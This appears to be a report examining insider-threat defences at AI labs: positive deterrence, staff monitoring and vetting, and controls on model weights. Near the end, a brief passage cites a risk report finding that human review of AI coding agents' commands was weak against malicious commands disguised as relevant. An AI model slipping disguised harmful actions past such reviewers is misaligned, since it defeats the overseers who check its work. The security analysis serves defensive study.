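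Fair treatment and supportive management usually go together, because fair treatment influences perceived support more than anything else does, according to *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016). They can also conflict. Employees feel most supported when managers help them by choice and not because a contract requires it. But a manager who gives one engineer an extra month of leave and refuses it to another breaks Leventhal's rule of consistency, and the second engineer may feel wronged.

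### What positive deterrence asks of managers

In 2016, CERT's researchers called the management practices behind positive deterrence "positive incentives"; they adopted the name "positive deterrence" later. The examples in the table are invented.

| Practice | What it involves | Example at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | Salaries in line with the industry, and a clear account of the whole package | The lab checks its cluster administrators' pay against rivals' offers, as it does for star researchers |
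| Transparent promotion | Known criteria, and a technical career path for people who don't want to manage | An engineer can reach the top pay grade without leading a team |
| Honest communication | Clear expectations from the start, reasons for bad news, and an apology where management was at fault | A manager explains why a project lost its chips and when the team can reapply |
| Help under stress | Flexible leave, a lighter workload, confidential counseling | A researcher with a sick parent hands over a deadline without penalty |
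| Trained supervisors | Training in feedback and difficult conversations, and rewards for managers who support their staff | The lab considers a manager's treatment of staff when it sets the manager's bonus |

Security staff control very little of how employees are managed. Kennedy interviewed 14 security practitioners for *Managing insider risk ‘entities’ as the route to security convergence* and found that people who manage insider risk often work apart from the rest of the organization. To use supportive management as a safeguard, a lab's security team would need the personnel department and every line manager to cooperate.

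The theoretical case for supportive management is strongest for the people whom technical limits restrain least. *Positive Deterrence and its Role in Countering Extremist Acts against Organizations* (Moore, 2021) draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of why people go along with a group. Some comply to gain rewards or avoid punishment, but only while someone is watching. Others value the relationship or share the group's goals, so they need less watching. An administrator who can delete the logs has little reason to fear being caught through them, but might still protect the weights out of loyalty.

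Research on organizational justice gives some reason to doubt that supportive management prevents theft. Perceived support is usually thought to work through exchange, with employees returning good conduct for good treatment. Colquitt and colleagues found that exchange could help explain effort but not misconduct, so support could make a lab's employees more helpful without making any of them less likely to steal. Liao and colleagues' finding that identity matters more than exchange is more encouraging for positive deterrence, which aims partly to build loyalty.

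### Three disgruntled insiders

For the 2016 study, Moore and colleagues first examined three incidents in which a disgruntled insider deliberately caused harm. Using public sources, they rated each insider's job engagement, perceived organizational support and connectedness with co-workers in an early, a middle and a late period. The ratings ran from −2 to +2. For support, −2 meant that the insider saw the organization as an antagonist.

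Support was negative overall in all three cases, engagement was negative in two, and connectedness was negative in one. Across the cases, all three measures declined over time. The researchers were surprised that some of these people got on fairly well with colleagues while betraying their employer and country. They concluded that support might matter most and made it the focus of their survey.

The selection of cases largely explains this result, because someone chosen for being disgruntled with an organization is very unlikely to have felt supported by it. The coders also knew how each case ended and had too little information to answer the standard questionnaire on the insider's behalf. It is also unclear how low support was, since the study's summary describes it as low but not necessarily extreme, while its conclusion calls it extremely negative.

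### The survey of 23 organizations

In August 2016 the researchers sent a questionnaire to members of the Open Source Insider Threat group, in which people who run insider threat programs share information. Of about 90 organizations, 25 responded, and 23 of those provided information about misbehavior. One person answered for each organization, typically someone in security, personnel or the legal department who knew about its insider cases.

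Respondents used Eisenberger's 36 statements and a 20-item justice questionnaire to rate how supported and fairly treated employees generally felt. They also estimated how often staff committed various acts of computer-related theft and sabotage. The researchers wrote the misbehavior questions themselves and lacked the resources for a pilot test.

All the answers were on five-point scales. An organization that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on the frequency of misbehavior (a slope of −1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.71 to −0.41). For justice, the slope was −0.35 (−0.78 to −0.12). Both slopes are statistically significant. The researchers fitted the lines with Deming regression, which allows for measurement error in both variables.

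Moore and colleagues took the steeper slope to mean that misbehavior correlates more strongly with support than with justice. But the strength of a correlation depends on how closely the data follow the line, which the slope does not measure. If justice ratings varied more between organizations, the slope for justice would be flatter even if the correlation were just as strong. The two intervals also overlap. The survey therefore does not show that a lab should put general support ahead of fair decisions.

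The researchers describe their sample as a snowball sample, which grows through personal contacts and trusted relationships rather than random selection, and they state that such a sample cannot support conclusions about organizations in general. Everyone they invited belonged to a group concerned with insider threats, and nearly three quarters of the organizations did not reply. Those with the worst problems may have been especially reluctant to answer.

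Many answers were also missing. Only five of the 23 respondents (22%) answered every question, and 65% gave no usable answer about how often staff plagiarized a co-worker. The researchers used software to generate five plausible values for each gap, based on the other answers, and combined the results. This is a respectable technique, but there were very few respondents to base the estimates on. The gaps also weren't random, since respondents who could not say how often wiretapping occurred had typically worked at their organization five years less than those who could.

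The most serious problem is that these are one person's impressions of everyone else. Someone who thinks badly of their employer may rate morale as low and misbehavior as common, which would produce a negative slope even if morale and misbehavior were unrelated. A security officer who has just dealt with several thefts may assume that the staff must be unhappy. Misbehavior could also reduce support, if thefts lead managers to impose stricter rules that employees resent.

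Moore and colleagues describe a better design, in which researchers would match employees who had committed such acts with similar colleagues at the same organization who had not, and compare how much support and justice each had experienced. Most collections of insider cases lack this comparison group. Moore and colleagues did not attempt the study, because people are unwilling to report their own offenses and some offenses would call for an investigation.

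### A simulation with an assumed attack rate

The third part of the study is a computer model of an organization with about 1,000 employees, who move between being satisfied and dissatisfied. Some dissatisfied employees become disgruntled, and a few of those attack the organization. The researchers adjusted the model's rates until the simulated workforce matched two published figures. A survey of US federal employees found that about 55% were satisfied with their organization, and the polling company Gallup classed 18% of American workers as "actively disengaged." The model treats all actively disengaged workers as disgruntled.

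That second step is questionable. Gallup described actively disengaged employees as more or less out to damage their company, but it identifies them through questions such as whether they know what their employer expects of them. A bored employee can score badly without wanting to harm anyone.

The model then assumes that 0.2% of disgruntled employees attack each year. The researchers put the number of disgruntled employees at about 150 (18% of exactly 1,000 would be 180), which gives

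150 × 0.002 × 20 years = 6 incidents

The model assumes that better management lowers the rate at which satisfied employees become dissatisfied, from 10% to 5% a month, and raises the rate at which dissatisfied employees recover, from 10% to 15%. Under these assumptions, incidents over the 20 years fall from six to about three.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Leave out hiring, departures and the 5% of staff whom the model treats as permanently dissatisfied. When 10% of each group switches every month, the two groups settle at the same size, so half the staff are dissatisfied. With the new rates, the dissatisfied share *d* settles where 5% of the satisfied equals 15% of the dissatisfied:

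0.05 × (1 − *d*) = 0.15 × *d*, so *d* = 25%

The number of dissatisfied people has halved, and because the model draws attackers from this group at assumed rates, the number of attacks also falls by about half. An attack rate of 0.1% gives three incidents without the improvement and about one and a half with it, and a rate of 0.4% gives 12 and six. The halving follows from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence about real organizations. Moore writes in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*, a 2017 paper on the same model, that the result "should not be surprising" because the model is linear.

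Two of the model's assumptions favor management measures. First, the improvement costs nothing and takes effect immediately, although federal employees' satisfaction had stayed at about 55% for several years. Second, every attacker in the model is disgruntled, so *g*, the share of the risk that comes from grievance in the earlier formula, is 1. If *g* is between 0.13 and 0.28, as Herbig's data on spies suggest, halving the risk from grievance would lower the total risk by only 7% to 14%.

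The model also estimates savings. It assumes that a satisfied employee misbehaves in some minor way once every two months and a dissatisfied one twice a month. Each minor act costs $500, and a serious incident costs $1 million. Under these assumptions, better management cuts the yearly cost from $6 million to $4.5 million. Only about $150,000 of that saving comes from serious incidents, because there are only 0.3 of them a year in the model before management improves. The rest comes from less everyday misbehavior, for which the evidence is much better. An organization could therefore have a good business reason to adopt these practices even if they did nothing for security.

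### How the 2016 results became standard advice

CERT's researchers presented the survey as exploratory and said that more work was needed to show whether support reduces misbehavior. Later publications mostly build on the same results. In *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat*, Moore, Cassidy and colleagues (2018) call positive incentives a missing dimension of most organizations' defenses. In 2021, Moore was still using the same 23 responses to show a link between support and misbehavior.

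CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, which many security managers consult, lists positive incentives as the 21st of its 22 best practices. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), who wrote the seventh edition, say its recommendations are based on an analysis of 3,000 insider cases. But the chapter on positive incentives reuses the charts of the three coded incidents and the survey.

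Others repeated the finding as a stronger claim. Quartz's *Insider risk management starts with insider goodwill*, an article sponsored by Microsoft, told managers that a study had linked perceived support to "a decrease in the number of insider incidents." The survey compared organizations at one point in time and did not track whether incidents decreased in any of them. Microsoft sells software for managing insider risk, which the article recommends.

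Government guidance has moved in the same direction. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2021) advised operators of US critical infrastructure on insider threat programs that focus on human behavior. DHRA's *Threat Lab Toolkit*, a US Defense Department collection, includes playbooks for improving an organization's culture and changing toxic workplaces. Lang's seven "commandments" also stress human factors, and Lang expects researchers to test and revise them.

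Evidence is thin for other personnel security measures as well as for positive deterrence. CREST's *Ten Top Tips on Insider Risk* describes personnel security in many organizations as "a motley assortment of policies and processes" with little evidence behind it. A lab that rejected supportive management for lack of evidence would have to question many of its other personnel measures too.

One later study, *The Enabling Role of Internal Organizational Communication in Insider Threat Activity* (Rice and Searle, 2022), did add a new case. Rice and Searle interviewed managers and employees at a high-security organization about a real insider incident. They concluded that the way information passed down from management, up from staff and between colleagues had helped make the incident possible. This supports the advice about honest communication, but people looking back on an incident can usually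 find a conversation that should have gone differently, whether or not it contributed.

### When loyalty raises the risk

Positive deterrence aims to make employees identify with their organization, and this can backfire. According to Moore, when employees see a conflict between how the organization behaves and the standards they think it should meet, those who care little about the organization may lose interest, while those who identify with it strongly and care about its welfare are more likely to dissent. Dissent can be useful if the organization has a good way to handle it, but Moore warns that it can also increase insider risk.

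In Moore's sketch of this idea, strong identification lowers the risk when the conflict is small and can raise it when the conflict is large. The curve is hypothetical, and Moore lists the tipping point as a question for research. If the pattern holds, a frontier lab that recruits people for their commitment to a mission might get years of loyalty from a researcher who feels well supported, and then face a more determined opponent if it drops a promise about safety, since a kind supervisor can't settle a moral grievance of that sort.

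### Trials of better management

Experiments show that organizations can improve how managers treat people. For *Losing Sleep over Organizational Injustice* (2006), Greenberg studied 467 nurses at four hospitals, two of which had reduced nurses' pay through a policy change. Supervisors at one of these hospitals and one of the other two received training in interactional justice. Nurses whose pay fell slept worse, but those with trained supervisors had less insomnia, and the difference remained six months later.

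*Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations* (Sule Alan, Gozde Corekcioglu and Matthias Sutter, 2023) reports a newer trial, with more than 3,000 office workers at the headquarters of 20 large Turkish companies. The researchers randomly assigned some of the companies to receive a training program that focused on how leaders behaved toward their subordinates. Employees at those companies were less likely to leave and more satisfied with their workplace.

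These trials support the fourth premise as far as it concerns everyday treatment, since a few training sessions apparently improved employees' working lives. But they measured sleep, satisfaction and departures, not theft or sabotage. The best evidence that a manager's conduct affects theft is still Greenberg's study of the factory pay cut. No published trial seems to have tested whether a support program reduces serious insider incidents.

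A trial like that would have to be very large. Suppose the simulation is right that an organization of 1,000 people has 0.3 serious incidents a year, and that better management halves the number. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 160 organization-years of data in each group, or about five years with 33 organizations running the program and 33 not. If only one employee in 10,000 commits a serious act each year, the trial would take about three times as long.

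No single lab could run that experiment, and all the frontier labs together would struggle to. A lab could instead train the supervisors of some teams before others and compare more common outcomes, such as unauthorized copying of files or attempts to get around access rules. The security staff counting these would need to be unaware of which teams' supervisors had been trained, as the people who counted Greenberg's inventory were unaware of his hypothesis. Even if violations fell, the lab would not know whether the training had any effect on the rare person prepared to steal a model.

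## Monitoring and vetting of staff, and whether they seem fair

The fifth premise of the argument for fair treatment is that reducing grievance lowers the risk to model weights enough to justify its cost alongside access controls. This depends partly on whether security measures themselves cause grievances. To find one thief, a lab has to monitor and vet thousands of honest people, some of whom will resent it. Studies find slightly more misconduct among monitored employees than among others, although employees object less when their employer is open about the monitoring and gives them some control over it.

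### How employers check their staff

Employers use several methods, which differ in when they apply and how much they reveal about a person.

- A background check comes before hiring. The employer confirms a candidate's identity and work history, looks for a criminal record and may read their social media posts.
- Continuous evaluation repeats parts of that check during employment, often through automated searches of arrest and debt records.
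- Activity logging records what staff do on the company's systems, such as which files they open and where they copy them.
- Behavioral analytics is software that searches those logs for departures from a person's own habits or those of colleagues in similar jobs, such as a first large download at 3 a.m.
- A leak investigation starts from a known disclosure and works backward through logs, messages and interviews. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company.

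The US government uses most of these methods on its roughly four million holders of security clearances. In *Control & Computer Security*, the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly explains the system to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Investigators sometimes trace an applicant's life back to the age of 18 and question neighbors. Agencies still assume that a hostile insider has got through, and a small team with access to many sources of data looks for signs of one. The government made such teams standard after Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks.

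That assumption is sensible, because background checks can find only what has already happened. Almost all of the American spies in Lang's figures seem to have decided to spy only after they were hired, so even a perfect check would have passed them.

Logs have been more useful in the cases at AI developers, but mostly for investigating afterwards. xAI used them to trace the copying attributed to Xuechen Li, and Google used them to trace the copying attributed to Linwei Ding.

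An employer could also test staff's loyalty by having someone pose as a buyer of secrets. Kelly says that testing a randomly chosen government employee this way would be highly unusual. Investigators would normally need reasonable suspicion first, partly to avoid entrapment, and a convincing approach takes a lot of time and skill. Fake phishing emails, which try to trick staff into giving up a password, are common and cheap, but they test for carelessness rather than disloyalty.

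### What labs and governments have adopted

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their vetting of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. In July 2025 it reported that OpenAI had tightened its vetting again, along with its controls on sensitive information. Neither company has published its criteria, so a rejected candidate can't tell whether the company applied them correctly. Anthropic has published more about monitoring, including a plan to have AI systems search its development logs for concerning behavior by insiders, which amounts to large-scale behavioral analytics.

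The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recommends background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to the weights of unreleased models. Because the recommendation depends on access, it covers an outside administrator but not a lawyer or recruiter who could not get access. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

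The US government has so far offered help instead of setting rules. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting," sharing threat intelligence and improving data center security.

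A lab can decline help with vetting. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. It sets no such penalty for refusing help with vetting.

Government help could be valuable because intelligence agencies may know that a candidate's former employer is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which no commercial background check would reveal. But the memorandum does not specify what information agencies may share about a candidate or whether the candidate can respond to it. Applicants for a government clearance generally receive written reasons for a refusal and can appeal. If a lab rejects an engineer after a private warning from an official, the engineer might never learn about the warning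 and so could not correct a case of mistaken identity.

The 120 days ran out on October 3. Six days later, and about nine days after OpenAI staff found a recorder, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on suspicion of bugging an OpenAI meeting room. Pandey (2026), in *Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found*, reports that OpenAI dismissed him. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, took the FBI's speed and its public announcement as signs that the stakes are high for the government and the labs. No new vetting rule for AI companies appears to have followed.

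### Why most alarms are false

Hostile insiders are so rare that even an accurate test mostly flags honest people. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, of whom two are hostile, and a test that catches 90% of hostile insiders but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average it flags

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 hostile insiders and 4,998 × 0.05 ≈ 250 honest employees

so only 1.8 of about 252 people, or 0.7%, are hostile. An investigator who treats each alarm as probable guilt will be wrong more than 99% of the time. The 90% figure describes how often the test flags a hostile insider, which is very different from how often a flagged employee is hostile.

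Narrowing the pool or adding another test improves these odds. The second test in the table is as accurate as the first, and the lab gives it only to people the first one flags.

| Procedure | Hostile insiders flagged | Honest staff flagged | Share of those flagged who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, all 5,000 staff | 1.8 | 250 | 0.7% |
| Two tests, all 5,000 staff | 1.6 | 12 | 11% |
| One test, 200 staff including both hostile insiders | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
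| Two tests, 200 staff including both hostile insiders | 1.6 | 0.5 | 77% |
| One test, 200 staff who are no more hostile than average | 0.07 | 10 | 0.7% |

In the last row, the lab monitors only the 200 people who can reach the weights, and they are no more likely to be hostile than anyone else. An alarm is then as likely to be false as before. Narrowing the monitoring is still worthwhile, because it spares 240 honest people an investigation and concentrates on those who could do the most damage.

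The second test also raises the chance of missing a hostile insider from 10% to 19%. It works this well only if the two tests make independent mistakes. An engineer who works at night before a deadline and downloads far more than usual may set off both. If the second test wrongly flags half of the honest people flagged by the first, 125 honest people remain under suspicion, and only 1.3% of those flagged by both tests are hostile.

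Continuous monitoring repeats the test, so false alarms accumulate. If each honest employee has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm every month, 46% of them, or about 2,300 people, will set off at least one in a year. The lab would need a far lower rate, but even at 0.1% a month, about 60 honest people would come under suspicion each year.

Ordinary shortcuts make it hard to keep the rate of false alarms low. Kelly says that most minor security violations come from people trying to get their work done. Shlegeris points out that these violations make malicious acts harder to spot. Many jobs at an AI lab involve moving large files, so an unusual transfer there is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it would be at a law firm.

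An alarm can still be useful if the lab responds in proportion. Checking whether a large transfer had a work ticket attached takes a few minutes and need not involve the employee. Suspending the employee's access and reading their messages does much more harm if the alarm is false. If that response turned one in 100 wrongly suspected employees hostile, the 250 false alarms would create 2.5 hostile insiders, more than the 1.8 the test caught.

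### What monitoring does to behavior

Monitoring can reduce theft. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff, and found that theft fell and sales rose, mostly because existing workers changed their behaviour. The software looked for one kind of misconduct, and a worker who voided a bill to pocket the cash could expect to be confronted about it.

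Across workplaces in general, monitoring is not associated with better behavior. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, combined 70 samples and found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitoring had small correlations with lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and more stress (0.11). In the 11 samples that measured counterproductive work behavior (2,815 people), monitoring correlated with slightly more of it (0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16).

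That correlation corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in misconduct. Misconduct could also lead to monitoring, since employers with a theft problem have the most reason to install it. Ten of the 11 samples came from outside the laboratory, where researchers rarely control who gets monitored.

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of more than 100 American employees, in which those who were monitored were more likely to steal office equipment, damage property and deliberately work slowly. In a follow-up experiment, another 200 employees did a series of tasks that gave them a chance to cheat. Half were told beforehand that they were under electronic surveillance, and they cheated more than the rest.

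Thiel and colleagues' explanation is that monitored people lose their sense of agency, the feeling of being responsible for their own conduct. Monitored participants were more inclined to blame their own actions on the person running the surveillance. But they cheated less if the administrator treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward. This evidence suggests a lab that monitors its staff has more reason to treat them fairly, because fairness limits one of monitoring's side effects.

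In an experiment reported in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021), online workers misbehaved less when the employer told them about its values, but also telling them about monitoring largely canceled the improvement. Labs that recruit people for a mission may have more goodwill to lose in this way.

People also differ in how they respond to monitoring. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes research by James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and colleagues at a call center company that varied how often it appeared to check employees' claims of success. Some employees cheated more when checks seemed rarer, as a purely calculating person would. Most of them thought the company treated them badly. Others did not change their behavior. Rebitzer describes them as conscience-driven employees who feel they owe the employer good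 conduct and may think worse of it if it monitors them strictly.

### Computer abuse and the limits of deterrence

Some research covers computer abuse, which is closer to the theft of weights. *When computer monitoring backfires* (Posey, Bennett and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 439 finance workers. Those who experienced more monitoring reported more abuse of their employer's computers, but not more antisocial behavior in general. Those who felt that monitoring invaded their privacy also saw their employer as less just.

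Willison and Warkentin (2013) argued in *Beyond deterrence* that security researchers paid too much attention to careless violations and the fear of punishment. They wanted more research on intentional abuse, including what happens before an employee weighs the risk of getting caught, such as disgruntlement over perceived injustice. Willison, Warkentin and Johnston (2017) tested part of this idea in *Examining employee computer abuse intentions* by giving people fictional scenarios with varied details and asking what they would do. Perceived injustice could lead people to intend to abuse computers, and the effect was stronger if they could excuse the act to themselves, for example by thinking that the company owed them something.

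People face no consequences for saying what they would do in a hypothetical scenario, so the scenarios can't show how many would go through with it. They do suggest that the two approaches work best on different people. The threat of detection should work best on someone who wants to profit from a theft, since they couldn't enjoy the profit in prison, and less well on someone who wants revenge and expects to be identified, as a person who publishes weights in anger might.

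### When monitoring does more harm than good

The possible increase in hostility can be set against the thefts that monitoring prevents. Suppose monitoring stops a share *s* of hostile insiders before they do any harm, but makes hostile insiders *k* times as common. The number who succeed is then *k*(1 − *s*) times what it was, so the lab is safer only if

*k* < 1/(1 − *s*)

If monitoring stops 90% of hostile insiders, it does more harm than good only if it also makes hostile insiders more than ten times as common. If it stops only 20%, a 25% increase in the number of hostile insiders would cancel the benefit.

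Siegel and colleagues' correlation gives a pessimistic estimate of *k*. If half of a study's participants are monitored, a correlation of 0.09 means the monitored half scores about 0.18 standard deviations higher on misconduct. In the bell-curve model of readiness to harm a lab, that shift raises the number of hostile insiders from 4 in 10,000 (the two in 5,000 above) to about 7.5 in 10,000, which makes *k* about 1.9. Monitoring would then have to stop nearly half of hostile insiders to be worthwhile.

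This estimate assumes that monitoring causes the whole correlation and that stealing weights is an extreme form of everyday misconduct. If either assumption is wrong, *k* is probably closer to 1. The result is therefore mainly an argument against broad surveillance that seldom stops anyone, such as regular screenshots of everybody's desktop. An alarm on copying the weights, like the restaurant software, covers a single act, and a good alarm may stop most attempts.

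### What makes monitoring seem fair

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. It found that monitoring in itself had almost no connection with perceived fairness, but some of its features mattered more. The figures below are adjusted for imprecise measurement.

| Feature | Correlation with perceived fairness | Samples (people) |
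|---|---|---|
| Any monitoring, compared with none | −0.04 | 10 (2,879) |
| Monitoring in more ways | −0.04 | 6 (2,678) |
| More invasive monitoring overall | −0.16 | 9 (3,190) |
| More openness about the monitoring | 0.22 | 8 (2,495) |
| More control for the employee over how and when it happens | 0.26 | 7 (2,292) |

The first two correlations are not statistically significant. But Thiel told BRINK News, in *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, that employees generally perceive less justice when an employer introduces monitoring, because they lose privacy and control. Both could be right if people object to monitoring at first and then get used to it. The employer's purpose may matter too. In Ravid and colleagues' analysis, monitoring to judge performance was associated with worse attitudes to work (−0.20), while monitoring for safety or administration was associated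 with slightly better ones (0.05), though only three samples measured the latter. Monitored people reported more stress whatever the purpose.

A lab can't give its staff much control over the most important logs, because a thief would switch them off. But it can, for example, let staff keep personal messages and health appointments off monitored devices. It can also promise that managers will not use security logs to judge anyone's productivity.

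Openness about monitoring also carries a risk, because a published list of every alarm would make it easier for a thief to evade them, as Ding allegedly evaded Google's software. But staff mainly need to know what the lab records, why, who can read the records and how long the lab keeps them, and the lab can tell them this without revealing what sets off an alarm.

The benefit of explaining monitoring is less certain. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining its scope and purpose raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%. But Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which the usual justifications did not improve people's view of companies that monitored heavily. Explaining a narrow measure is probably easier than making a sweeping one acceptable. A lab that monitors very heavily may also lose recruits, since the same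 study found candidates less willing to accept offers from such companies.

Leventhal's rules for a fair procedure suggest further improvements, although nobody seems to have tested them on security monitoring at a lab. One rule, correctability, requires that employees be able to answer an accusation before it damages their career. American law already provides something similar for background checks. An employer that uses an outside company's report must get the candidate's written consent, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Employees usually have no such right when a lab investigates them using its own logs.

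Kelly recommends keeping the insider threat team somewhat independent of the security department, which would help suppress bias. An engineer who has criticized the lab's security should not be investigated by the people they criticized. The team could also record why it opened each case, so that a reviewer can check whether it investigates outspoken employees more often than quiet ones.

To be consistent, the lab has to monitor its executives too. Exempting them would be unfair, and it would also be poor security because they can order exceptions to the rules. If the chief executive's access to the weights sets off the same alarms as everyone else's, an engineer has less reason to take an alarm as a personal insult.

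### Vetting by nationality

The hardest question of fairness is whether labs should look more closely at staff from particular countries. There is a serious case for doing so, because a lab that ignored foreign ties altogether would miss a common route to espionage. Divided loyalties were a common motive among the more recent spies in Herbig's collection. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese citizens and organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and a government can put pressure on an engineer whose parents still live under its control.

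But nationality is a very crude measure of those ties. Suppose 1,500 of the lab's 5,000 employees come from countries of concern, and each is ten times as likely to be hostile as other employees. About 1.6 of the two expected hostile insiders would then belong to this group, so even with this large difference in risk, only about one in 900 of its members would be hostile. The check would also miss hostile insiders from other countries, such as the Americans who make up Herbig's entire collection.

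US law limits how a lab may vet its staff. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, meaning where a person or their ancestors came from. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing, and protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Engineers on temporary work visas, who often have the most to lose, don't get the same protection.

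Both laws have exceptions for certain government security requirements. A voluntary partnership under NSPM-11 probably would not qualify, because it does not require a lab to exclude anyone.

Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, so the employer may need a license and has to ask about citizenship. But permanent residents are exempt, and an employer that asks for too much information can break the law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show a foreign passport.

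This kind of suspicion affects many innocent people. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, investigated many scientists with Chinese connections, and several prosecutions collapsed. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, most of them near the end of the program, and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and that many had thought about leaving the country. Nearly all of the respondents had presumably done nothing wrong, though they volunteered for the survey and may have been more worried than their colleagues.

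A lab can cause similar offense without vetting anyone. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation" was one of his reasons. He only changed employers, but he took his knowledge of Anthropic's work to a competitor.

A fairer policy would ask everyone about particular ties, whatever their nationality. For staff with access to the weights, a lab could require disclosure of foreign government funding, second jobs, and any approach from a foreign official or a stranger asking about their work. The burden would still be unequal, because employees from some countries would have more to disclose; Kelly and Shlegeris joke about how convenient it is when a new recruit has never left the country. But staff could see what the lab was asking and why, and an honest answer could clear up a concern.

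For security, the most important part of monitoring and vetting may be getting staff to report attempts to recruit or pressure them. An engineer whose family comes under pressure from a foreign government needs to be able to tell the lab early, while it can still move them to other work or bring in the FBI, but an engineer who expects to lose their job for having relatives abroad has a strong reason to say nothing.

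## Access controls compared with fairness measures

Access controls limit what anyone can do with a model's weights, so they can work even if the lab doesn't know who is hostile or why. Fair treatment mainly influences people with a grievance. The fifth premise is that reducing grievance is worth its cost when compared with access controls. Under rough assumptions, cutting the number of people who can reach the weights lowers the risk of theft far more than halving disgruntlement does. The difference is much smaller for sabotage and for the theft of training methods, because a lab can't keep most of its researchers away from the code and ideas they work with.

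### Fewer people, and a second person to approve

A lab can shorten the list of people with access by removing those who haven't used it lately. It can also replace standing access, which an employee holds all the time, with access for a single task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a security drive that began in April 2026 reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but it doesn't give the size of the reduction. These limits slow researchers down, because someone who used to open a file directly has to ask a colleague or wait for a tool.

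Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and has a second person authorize access, which expires automatically. Because of the two-person approval, a thief needs an accomplice or a careless approver, and an outsider can't get the weights just by taking over one employee's account.

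Carelessness among approvers is probably the bigger weakness. Almost every request is honest, so approvers get used to saying yes. Anthropic described a similar problem in its February 2026 risk report. Its staff review many of the commands that AI coding agents propose, but this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because staff so rarely saw one. Malicious requests for weights are presumably rarer still. A lab could keep approvers alert by occasionally submitting a test request with a poor reason.

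If a lab handles 100 requests a day and each takes two people 15 minutes, the requests take up 50 hours of staff time a day, the work of about six full-time employees. The delay may be a bigger problem than the staff time, especially if a training run fails at night and the only approver is asleep.

### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a lab can slow down a thief by capping the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold them. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about half an hour at one gigabyte a second, but about 23 days at one megabyte a second. The cap gives security staff more time to notice and stop the copying, so it helps little if nobody is monitoring for it. The lab also has to base the cap on the smallest copy worth stealing, since a compressed model takes less time to copy.

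In May 2025, Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary and experimental. It said that to build them, it had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems. By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it.

Researchers run into such limits when they move a dataset between clusters or send results to an outside partner. They ask for exceptions, and each exception is a possible way out for the weights. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses as unfinished work. A lab that sells access to its models can't disconnect them completely, because customers need answers over the internet. But those answers are mostly text, which is very small compared with the weights.

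Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so a lab also needs to control what people can plug in and carry away. Traffic limits also do almost nothing to protect training methods, which can fit in an email.

### Interfaces and hardware that keep the weights out of reach

A hardened interface lets researchers work with a model without handling the weights file. They ask the software to run a prompt, fine-tune the model on some data or measure what happens in one of its layers, and they get back only the result. The lab has to limit the detail in these results, because enough precise measurements could help someone reconstruct the weights. The interface is hardest on people who study the inner workings of models, since an engineer may have to add a function for every new kind of experiment.

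An incident from April 2026 illustrates the benefit. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document of that name, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected organizations. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks but never had the weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had stolen a copy of the weights.

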